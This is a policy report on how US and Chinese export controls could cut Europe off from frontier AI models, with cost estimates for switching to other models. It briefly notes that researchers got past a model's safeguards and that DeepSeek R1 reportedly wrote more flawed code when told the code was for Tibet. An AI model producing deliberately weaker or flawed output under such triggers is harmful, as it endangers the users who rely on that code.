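The liberal Renew group in the European Parliament condemned what it called Trump's decision to restrict European access, in a statement by Aziz-Rohlje (2026), *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models*. The Parliament was debating technological sovereignty the following day. Politicians in several countries took the weekend's events as a warning against relying on technology that others control. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control, and the Finnish MEP Aura Salla said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. *Dependence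 Day?* (2026), by France's AI and Digital Council, described the episode as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. The German Greens later cited the June order in a Bundestag motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* ("Making Europe a location for AI").

Keir Starmer's office lobbied the White House over the weekend for a British exemption, but a source told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Few countries had a better case, since Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners and its AI Security Institute had helped test the model in question. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials indicated that if they lifted the controls, they would probably do so worldwide rather than country by country, as later happened with Fable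 5.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in the French resort of Evian from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the US were "quite annoyed and upset". Several delegations raised the restrictions with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, according to a diplomatic source cited by The Jerusalem Post. They discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use advanced American models despite the restrictions.

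President Macron, the host, made the most public case for it. He said it was good that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reports. He also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy US AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. He promised more French money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, was gentler, praising US moves to make AI firms behave responsibly and saying it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models.

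Little came of this in writing. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Macron said he expected progress on access in the coming weeks. By 25 June the Commission was in talks with the White House about access to a private company's product.

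### How access came back

The first relief went to Americans. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 without a licence. The Europeans had been using the phrase "trusted partners" in Evian, and it also appears in Trump's June executive order on AI. But according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Lutnick's list consisted of more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

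The letter also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. A German engineer at an American bank on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the security team of a bank in Frankfurt could not. Commerce had kept everyone out for two weeks because of a risk attached to foreigners, and it was now deciding access by employer. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

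Those controls ended on Tuesday, 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day to users in every country, first on Anthropic's own services and then through the large cloud companies. In exchange, Anthropic introduced a better filter and made the government a set of promises. Anthropic trained the filter to stop the technique in Amazon's report, and says it does so in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so European customers got back a slightly more restricted model.

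Anthropic promised to give US government officials earlier access to new models to test before release, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also agreed to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

None of these terms concerns nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals, and the answer appears to be nothing. Foreigners regained access to the same model with a better filter. Together with Sacks's account, this suggests that the ban on foreigners was mainly a way to force an American company to withdraw or repair a product. Export law was the tool Commerce had available, and it works by restricting foreigners. Birchall's description of European customers as "collateral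 damage" seems about right.

This makes the case a poor precedent for a lasting ban or one aimed at Europe. There is little sign that Washington wanted anything from its allies in June, although Renda told Fortune that the case was "inaugurating an era" in which the US uses AI as a weapon against traditional allies. Washington made no demands of them, and it lifted the controls once it had settled with Anthropic. But Europe's good relations with Washington did not protect it in a dispute it had no part in. An official who wants to discipline an American developer can impose such controls again in an afternoon, even without a grievance against a European country.

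The quarrel with Anthropic doesn't explain everything either. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers. The government had requested this limit, not ordered it, and it too was temporary. Still, it suggests that officials were worried about a class of models as well as a company they disliked. On the weekend of the shutdown, one official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In July Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary review process.

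Mythos 5 took longer to reach Europe. When Fable returned, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government about its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. On 1 July it added that access to both models was restored, but didn't specify whether this included the foreign partners. ENISA got access only in September, 11 weeks after the first American institutions. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the access on 10 September. OpenAI had been much faster. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that it gave the agency GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's release on 3 September.

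The June directive explains only part of the delay. ENISA had been negotiating terms before the order, and the EU first had to arrange a secure way of using the model. By September, Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get the new model for testing before launch either, although comparable American organisations had it. The Financial Times called it the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before release, and said British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies. Anthropic has not explained its decision, which it made two months after the export controls ended.

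## Could China withhold its models too?

China could withhold its models, and its government has begun writing rules that would let it do so. Seventeen days before Mensch spoke in Berlin, the Chinese commerce and science ministries published a draft that would put the country's most capable AI models under export control. Unlike the June directive, the draft would restrict the transfer of the models themselves but not API access.

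Chinese models mostly reach Europe as open weights. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have all published weights that companies abroad run on their own or rented machines. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes adoption of such models as widespread and suggests it might change who relies on whom for AI.

### The Chinese export lists

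China has three main lists of controlled exports, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two cover dual-use items and are based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and the dual-use regulations of 2024. The third, which dates from 2001 and is based on foreign trade law, covers technologies whose export the state prohibits or restricts. China's commerce ministry (2025) explains that companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence for a restricted one. To export any other technology, they need only register the contract.

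China can also use the Export Control Law to restrict items that aren't on its lists of controlled items. In October 2025 the ministry used it to require licences for rare-earth technology, and for unlisted goods, technology and services that the exporter knew would substantially help rare-earth production abroad. Beijing suspended the measure a month later in a trade truce with Washington, but it could introduce a similar one for AI. On 24 July 2026 Beijing used the same law to put 14 EU organisations on its control list, which lets the ministry stop Chinese exporters from supplying them with dual-use items, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre (2026).

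Beijing has so far preferred to control AI software through the catalogue. In the summer of 2020, the first Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. On 28 August, the two ministries added technology for pushing personalised content to the restricted part of the catalogue, a description that fits TikTok's recommendation algorithm. ByteDance now needed a licence to transfer the algorithm to an American buyer, and experts cited in IT Architects Alliance's *Will TikTok's Core Algorithm Face Export Bans?* advised such companies to pause their negotiations. The restriction didn't affect TikTok's European users, because it covered moving the technology abroad, not using the app.

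### Companies, staff and models

In 2026 the Chinese government blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI developer with Chinese roots. Manus's AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, attracted worldwide attention in the spring of 2025. Rong (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world") that the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and that in December Meta announced it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. The state planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus declared itself an independent company again.

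The government has also tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology and extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private firms. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes later meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to people familiar with the talks, officials discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, and whether to treat leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Two of these people said the limits might apply only to future models, which fits Mensch's remark about the next generation.

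According to OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times report, officials were considering limits on foreigners' downloads of model weights but would still let them use the models as a service. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had suggested stricter rules, under which developers of basic open-source tools would make a simple filing, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay inside China or remain unpublished.

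Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, the model that had prompted American officials to restrict exports, and feared that Washington might use it against China.

Some Chinese developers keep their best models closed without being ordered to. Alibaba published the weights of many Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max, its strongest in September 2025, only as a service. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed too. The reason is commercial, since a developer that gives its weights away has to compete with every cloud company that can run them.

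### The October draft

The draft of 16 October 2026 would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the draft's annex item by item. A large model would fall into the restricted part of the catalogue if it used at least 10^26 operations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. The training threshold is the same one the Biden administration chose for the AI Diffusion Rule.

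The top-ten condition would cover strong models that fall below both fixed thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the size limit, but Rong notes that it ranks in the top ten. Almost any Chinese frontier model would therefore need a licence. A model below the fixed thresholds could stop needing one once ten others had overtaken it.

Restrictions also apply to models of any size trained on "important data", and the draft bans the export of models trained on "core data" and then offered as a service. Both are categories in Chinese data security law, and core data is more sensitive and closely tied to national security. The categories are broad enough to give officials considerable discretion, and a customer in Europe cannot check what data a developer used for training.

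How much this would affect a European user depends on how they get the model. China's commerce ministry covered most of the cases in a question-and-answer text published by Xinhua, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How a restricted model reaches Europe | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
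| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installation of unpublished weights on a customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The draft would therefore change little at first for the engineer in Augsburg. The engineer's company could keep sending requests to Alibaba's servers and running any model it had already downloaded. It would face an obstacle if it wanted Baidu to install ERNIE 5.0 in the company's own data centre. Rong points out that ERNIE has more than 2 trillion parameters and, because it is closed, does not qualify for the exemption for public technology. Under the existing regulations, the authorities have 30 working days to decide on an application to export a restricted technology, and the exporter needs another permit after signing the contract.

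The ministry's assurance about API access covers restricted models but not prohibited ones, so a service built on a model trained on core data might be cut off. The draft would also ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict the export of technology for finding software flaws with AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are trying to develop their own versions of Mythos. If they succeed, those models may be as hard for European cyber defenders to obtain as Mythos itself.

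Open releases look safe for now. The ministry promised to grant automatic licences almost as soon as companies applied, and it said it wanted to encourage open source. Still, a developer in China would need a licence to publish a frontier model, whereas US export rules exclude published software. Chinese officials would know about a release beforehand, and they could end automatic licensing just by changing the rules for one category.

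Companies already have to register before they export a technology on the draft list, a requirement that took effect on 16 October. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes a report, published six days later by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange only that it had completed the registration for some of its models, and Token Runner stresses that registering is not the same as getting a licence. Either way, Beijing let two leading developers through within a week. The public could comment on the draft list until 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have published a final catalogue since.

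### What a downloaded copy is worth

Neither government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek published V4-Pro on Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the model and has no clause for withdrawing that permission. If Beijing ordered DeepSeek to delete the files, copies would remain on servers around the world. Their owners could still run the model without contacting DeepSeek, and could upload it again.

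Keeping a copy is easier than running it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE's *China* (2026), a risk briefing. If a compressed version uses half a byte for each parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. One of Nvidia's H100 chips has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need at least 18 of them to hold the weights, plus memory to run the model. Most firms would instead rent access to a copy from a cloud provider. If that provider is European, neither Beijing nor Moonshot could shut off access.

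The company hosting a Chinese model may well be American, though, and Washington could then cut off access. Trivium China, a research firm, reports that after Moonshot released K3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. If the US sanctioned Moonshot, American platforms and cloud companies would probably have to stop offering its models. European firms with their own copies could keep using them, but others would lose their usual supplier.

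A Chinese ban would take away everything the developer does after the download. Improved versions would certainly stop, and the developer's hosted service could disappear too if Beijing went further than the October draft. Developers usually fix a model's faults by training it further and publishing new weights. Without those, a company that discovers a way around the model's safeguards would have to build its own filter or retrain the model. The licence allows this, but few companies have the staff for it.

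A downloaded model still works as well after a year, but users compare it with newer ones. In 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January, a better version of its general model V3 in March, a better R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. A company that lost access to new weights after January would have missed four improved models by the end of the year, plus an experimental version released in September.

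The best American models change about as quickly. When Kimi K3 came out, independent evaluators placed it behind only Fable 5 and a version of GPT-5.6 among model families. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven weeks later. An old copy also lacks information about events, laws or programming tools newer than its training data, although users can supply some of this with each request. A model's age hardly matters for sorting invoices, but a copy used to write software could lose much of its value within a year, because customers pay for the newest model to get fewer mistakes.

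Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before the October draft, therefore advises companies to stop assuming that every new Chinese model will be released worldwide with downloadable weights, and to keep a second provider ready.

### European limits on Chinese models

European authorities already restrict some uses of Chinese AI services. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data in January 2025, after the company argued that European law did not apply to it. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. She found that DeepSeek sent users' data to China without showing that it would remain protected to a European standard, as EU law requires. The Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from its public administration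 in July 2025.

These measures mainly concern data leaving Europe, so they affect hosted services much more than model weights. The Czech cybersecurity agency exempted DeepSeek's open models from its warning if users install them locally, without contact with the company's servers. A hospital that runs such a model in its own data centre sends no patient records to China.

Running a model locally does not remove every security concern. CrowdStrike, a US security firm, tested the downloadable version of R1 in November 2025 and found severe flaws in 19 per cent of the code it wrote under ordinary conditions. The share rose to 27 per cent when testers told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that anyone had introduced the flaws deliberately.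 Even if they were unintended, a bank or power company could reasonably refuse to use the model.

EU rules may become stricter. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU exclude suppliers it considers high-risk from critical sectors. China's commerce ministry answered press questions about the draft in April, according to the Shenzhen trade centre's bulletin for that month. The debate has mostly been about network equipment, and it is less clear how such rules would treat a file of model weights that has no connection to its developer.

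The Chinese draft would leave API access unrestricted but require a licence to transfer model weights. This is a problem for European users, because European data protection law makes it hard to send personal data to a server in China and much easier to use a local copy. A hospital in Leipzig that wants a new Chinese model to summarise patient records needs the weights, so the ministry's promise about API access is of little use to it.

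## What would European companies lose if access were cut?

Most European companies used no AI in 2025, so a cut-off that year would hardly have affected them. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees used AI, up from 7.7 per cent in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The 2025 share ranged from 5.2 per cent in Romania to 42 per cent in Denmark.

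Eurostat counts a company as an AI user if it has any one of several AI technologies, so a firm with a simple text-mining program counts as much as one whose programmers work with a frontier model all day. Only 8.8 per cent used AI to generate written or spoken language, a use closer to what a cut-off would affect. The survey leaves out businesses with fewer than ten people and some sectors, including finance, according to the method notes for the 2024 round reprinted in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. Banks are probably among the heavier users.

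### Whose models European companies use

Surveys from 2026 find many more users. In Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026), published in March, 41 per cent of German companies with 20 or more employees used AI, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. A Eurobarometer survey from October, covered in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), put the share at 42 per cent among small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms. But the survey also counted software that helps managers plan shifts or monitor performance, which doesn't always involve AI, and most users described their use as limited and experimental.

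There seems to be no EU-wide survey of whose AI models companies use. In a survey of 603 companies in Germany, published in September, Bitkom (2026) found that 76 per cent of those using AI used OpenAI's ChatGPT and 35 per cent used Microsoft Copilot. Only 2 per cent used DeepSeek and 1 per cent used Alibaba's Qwen. Companies could evidently name more than one product, and the figures don't show how much work depends on each. They may also leave out models built into other software, because a company may not know which model its translation service uses.

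Even so, a Chinese export ban alone would disrupt few German companies today. Chinese models matter more as a fallback if the American ones become unavailable, so losing both, the scenario Mensch described, would be much worse than losing either one.

Payment data also suggest heavy dependence on American suppliers. Moss' *2026 European SaaS & AI Spending Report* (2026) analysed €302 million of spending on company cards. It found that 52.3 per cent of the companies paid for AI tools, and that OpenAI had the most customers but Anthropic received most of the money. The data cover only card spending by Moss' own customers, and big companies usually pay for software by invoice.

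Other companies depend on American models indirectly. GreenPT (2026), an AI vendor, found that 221 of 514 German AI companies disclosed which models they ran. Of those, about 53 per cent relied on a US provider and about 10 per cent on Mistral. A customer of a German firm that relies on a US provider could lose a product it uses without ever having signed a contract with an American company. In a survey by DIHK (2026), the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, most businesses considered themselves largely or completely dependent in AI, cloud services and office software. Machine software was the only category where most did not.

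The cloud figures are the most lopsided. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70 per cent of the European market, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers have 15 per cent, down from 29 per cent in 2017, and smaller American and Asian companies have the rest. These shares cover revenue from rented computing infrastructure, development platforms and hosted private clouds, and exclude subscription software such as Microsoft 365 and servers that companies keep in their own buildings.

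### Four kinds of cut-off

A government could ban much more than the next generation of models, which was all that Mensch spoke of in Berlin.

| What the order covers | What stops | How soon | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models only | Upgrades | At the next release | Current models, until the provider retires them |
| Current models by API | Chat and coding assistants, and products built on them | Within hours | Cloud services, open-weight models, European models |
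| Models hosted in US firms' European data centres | The same tools, even if the data never left Europe | Within hours | Cloud services, including open-weight models on rented chips |
| The cloud service itself | Email, files, databases and any model running there | Within hours or days | A company's own servers, European providers |

Under a ban on new models, the company in Augsburg could carry on as before until its provider retired the old model. Developers retire models fairly quickly to free chips for newer ones. Anthropic switched off Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, 16 months after releasing it. A ban on new models would therefore cut Europeans off from all of a developer's models in a year or two. The developer could leave an old model running to keep its European customers, but it might earn more by using the chips for a newer one.

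An API ban takes effect much faster. In June, users lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic. They could go back to older American models, but an order covering every current model would take those away too. Copilot would then stop working in Word and Excel, though the programs themselves would still open.

Many European customers use American models that Amazon, Microsoft or Google host in Frankfurt or Dublin, so that their data stays in the EU. This helps them comply with data protection law but doesn't shield them from a US order, because the American company operating the servers has to obey it wherever the servers are. Amazon withdrew Anthropic's models in all regions in June, so the only API ban so far also covered models hosted in Europe.

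A rule that covers only model weights, like the Biden administration's, might keep a new model off servers in Frankfurt but still let European companies use it on servers in Virginia. That would not help a hospital that has to keep patient data in Europe.

Microsoft offers some protection against being cut off. Its British vice-president, Hugh Milward, told members of parliament in February 2026 that Azure Local can handle certain types of work for a period while disconnected from the company's network (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). He didn't say whether that included running a frontier model.

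If the US banned the cloud service itself, losing AI would be a small part of the damage. The machine builder would lose its email, drawings and order books, and also its open-weight model if that ran on Amazon's servers. How quickly it recovered would depend on whether it had backups elsewhere. *'Getting control where we can'* (Gerut, 2026) reports that European providers would have to grow to nearly six times their present sales to take over the three American companies' business, and that they would need chips that mostly come from US firms.

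### Earlier interruptions

The nearest precedent for a ban on new products only is the case of Huawei, the Chinese phone maker. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a listed company without a licence. Huawei phones already on sale kept Google's app store, but the Mate 30 launched that September without it. Owners of the older phones lost little at first, but Huawei lost most of its European phone business over the next few years, partly because Washington also cut off its supply of chips.

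US sanctions have interrupted services for ordinary customers too. In July 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. That October Adobe told customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts in three weeks because of a US presidential order, but it then obtained a US licence and kept them open. These places were under US sanctions, though, and were not US allies.

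The best-known European case involves Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump sanctioned him on 6 February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the same denial to Politico, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. The denial is consistent with the news report, since Khan could have lost his account while everyone else at the court kept theirs.

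Milward told the British committee that ending Khan's access had been the court's decision, not Microsoft's. Martin Wrigley, a committee member, told him that Khan was cut off "because you did that", and Milward answered that the court could switch its own users on and off. It is still unclear who disconnected Khan, but neither man disputed that the disconnection resulted from the sanctions.

By the end of 2025 the US had sanctioned 11 officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC). American companies and individuals may not provide "financial, material, or technological" services to people under these sanctions, as the criminal law scholar Benjamin Thorne explains in *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Violations can bring 20 years in prison. The prosecutor's office worked more slowly in the first months because staff weren't sure what might break the rules, and the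 court backed up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving it. Thorne thinks sanctions on the whole court would halt its work.

The International Criminal Court confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state. Months later it was still using Microsoft products, and Thorne could not say how much of the move was complete. The court had a stronger reason to leave Microsoft than almost any European business has, so a company that expects to move entirely to another cloud supplier within weeks is probably too optimistic.

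Providers can also technically cut off part of a customer's service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled a set of services for one unit of Israel's defence ministry, as Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. Microsoft made that decision itself after a press report, not on a US order. But a government that wanted to cut off one European ministry or arms maker would not have to cut off a whole country.

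### What a weaker model costs

Coding tests give a rough idea of how much better each generation of models is than the last. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if the program passes its tests after the model changes the code. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet solved 49 per cent in October 2024, 62 per cent in February 2025, 73 per cent in May and 77 per cent in September.

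A company one version behind would have trailed by 4 to 13 percentage points. One still using the October 2024 version would have trailed by 28 points within a year. The last gain looks small partly because the models had fewer unsolved problems left, so it may understate the improvement on harder work.

Suppose the company in Augsburg is a machine builder with 200 software developers. It loses its American coding model and switches to the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Each developer costs the company €96,000 a year for 1,600 hours of work, or €60 an hour.

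Five people need two months to set up the servers, connect the programming tools, rewrite the standing instructions written for the old model, and test the new one on the company's own code. That comes to about 1,330 hours, or €80,000. The 200 developers also lose two working days each getting used to the new model, which costs €192,000 in total.

K3's weights need at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, even in compressed form. Servers usually hold eight, so one copy takes 24 chips, and the company wants a second copy for busy hours and breakdowns. Suppose it can rent chips for €3 an hour each:

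48 chips × €3 × 8,760 hours = €1.26 million a year,

or about €6,300 per developer. Mensch gave a higher figure when he spoke to French deputies in May. He put a permanent AI assistant at about €10,000 per employee a year, Paperjam reports, which would be €2 million for this company. He sells such assistants, but his figure is at least of the same order.

The company could spend much less by choosing a smaller model. Mistral's Devstral 2, an open-weight coding model from December 2025, has 123 billion parameters and runs on four H100s. Running two copies would cost about €210,000 a year at the same rate, plus a licence fee for larger companies.

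The gap between models at the end of 2025 is a reasonable guide to the loss in task success. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 81 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, while the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 73 and 71 per cent, so the example assumes a gap of 10 percentage points. If each developer gives the model ten tasks a week for 40 weeks, the company gives it 80,000 tasks a year, and 8,000 more of them fail. If a developer needs an hour to fix each failure, the extra failures cost the company €480,000 a year.

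If the company had paid about as much for its American model as it now pays for chips, the change would cost it roughly €750,000 in the first year, or 4 per cent of its spending on developers. That would be a noticeable expense, but the company would easily survive it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each failure wastes one hour. As developers hand over longer tasks, a failure wastes more time, and at four hours per failure the first-year cost rises to about €2.2 million. Mensch told the deputies that some users become five to twenty times as productive. If gains that large held across a whole department, which is hard to believe, a cut-off would be even more expensive. For example, if the American model made developers five times as productive and the replacement only four times, the company would need 250 developers to do the work of 200, at an extra €4.8 million a year.

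The rent for the chips is the other weak point. One company changing models can rent 48 chips without raising the price, but in a cut-off, thousands of European companies would look for chips in the same week, and the price would rise or the chips would run out. A machine builder would also want to check the new model's code especially carefully, given the flaws that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's R1. A two-month switch is realistic only for a company that already knows where it would run a replacement.

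### When attackers have the newer model

A weaker coding assistant only makes a machine builder less productive, but a security team with a weaker model may also face attackers who have the better one. If a new model finds flaws that older ones miss, programs checked only with the older models are at risk until someone fixes those flaws.

A ban would restrict law-abiding companies more than criminals or foreign intelligence services. A bank in Frankfurt would obey it, while a criminal group could try to get in with a stolen American account, and a foreign intelligence service might steal the weights or have a comparable model of its own. Developers can look for such misuse, but it is harder to identify than a bank that has given them its address.

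European companies would still benefit when American companies used the new model to fix flaws in their own products. If Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, a company in Augsburg would get the fix by installing the update. The danger is greater for software that nobody in the United States has a reason to check, such as the control program of a German milling machine or the records system of a regional hospital group. The makers of such software would have to search for flaws with whatever model they could still get.

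The further the restricted model is ahead of the alternatives, the more defenders lose without it. Anthropic says other models could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. If so, losing the newest model would not have stopped defenders from finding them. Other models may miss harder flaws, and defenders without the restricted model have no good way to find out which ones.

Some of the protection doesn't require the newest model. A group of economists and other experts wants EU institutions and member states to build up technical expertise and harden critical infrastructure against AI-related attacks, according to *Rechenleistung, Resilienz, Souveränität* in *manage it*. An operator can already install updates faster, take old machines off the internet and check its code with an open-weight model. These measures make an attack harder even when the attacker knows of a flaw the operator has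 missed.

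## How likely is a lasting cut-off?

Europeans will probably keep getting the best American models, though some will arrive late or in a restricted version. A complete and lasting ban is much less likely. There seems to be no published forecast of how likely the United States or China is to cut Europe off, so any estimate has to rest on the incentives and past behavior of governments and companies.

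### Security reasons to hold models back

The best argument for expecting a cut-off is that the newest models can do real damage. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with some of its ten or more rounds of scrambling removed. Researchers often test AES this way. Neither attack affected a system in use.

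By December the findings were more serious. In a joint statement with OpenAI on the 5th, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, which use different mathematics, did not share the weaknesses. Even so, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

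Such findings give a government good reason to care who can use the model. Someone else with access might find the same weaknesses before banks and public offices replace the old algorithms, which usually takes years. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, but Amazon's researchers already found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June.

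Intelligence agencies may have another reason, which they are less likely to give in public. An agency that can read other countries' messages benefits when few others can, and its targets may include allies. In 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had monitored Angela Merkel's phone. But in December the NSA publicly urged a quick move to the new standards, which doesn't suggest that it wants to keep this ability to itself, because the move will also make the weaknesses useless to American spies.

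Outsiders are less sure how large the jump in hacking ability was. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Seven months is not long, and withholding the American model from Europeans achieves very little once rival models, including Chinese ones, have the same ability. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside America are also doing this research.

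The same dangers are also a reason to give allies access to the models. In June several intelligence agencies jointly warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months away and urged organisations to use AI in their defence, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies repeated the warning in August. A European bank with unpatched software is a risk to the American banks it deals with. Ursula von der Leyen made this point to the G7 leaders in June, saying that "our financial systems are interconnected", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

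The US government seems to accept this, at least for its closest partners. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the encryption findings after a US briefing. But it is much easier for the US to tell an ally about a flaw than to share the model used to find it.

### Limits that companies set themselves

A company can keep a model from Europeans without any government order. Anthropic did so in April 2026, when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, at first all American. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a former acting US commerce secretary, recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that he heard foreign diplomats complain about the American head start even before the June directive.

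OpenAI did something similar in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the strongest abilities at first. Everyone else could use the rest of the model.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Amodei, announced a pause on general releases of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. He also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable. He wants the United States to maintain export controls against China,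 and democratic governments to work with the industry on the pace of AI.

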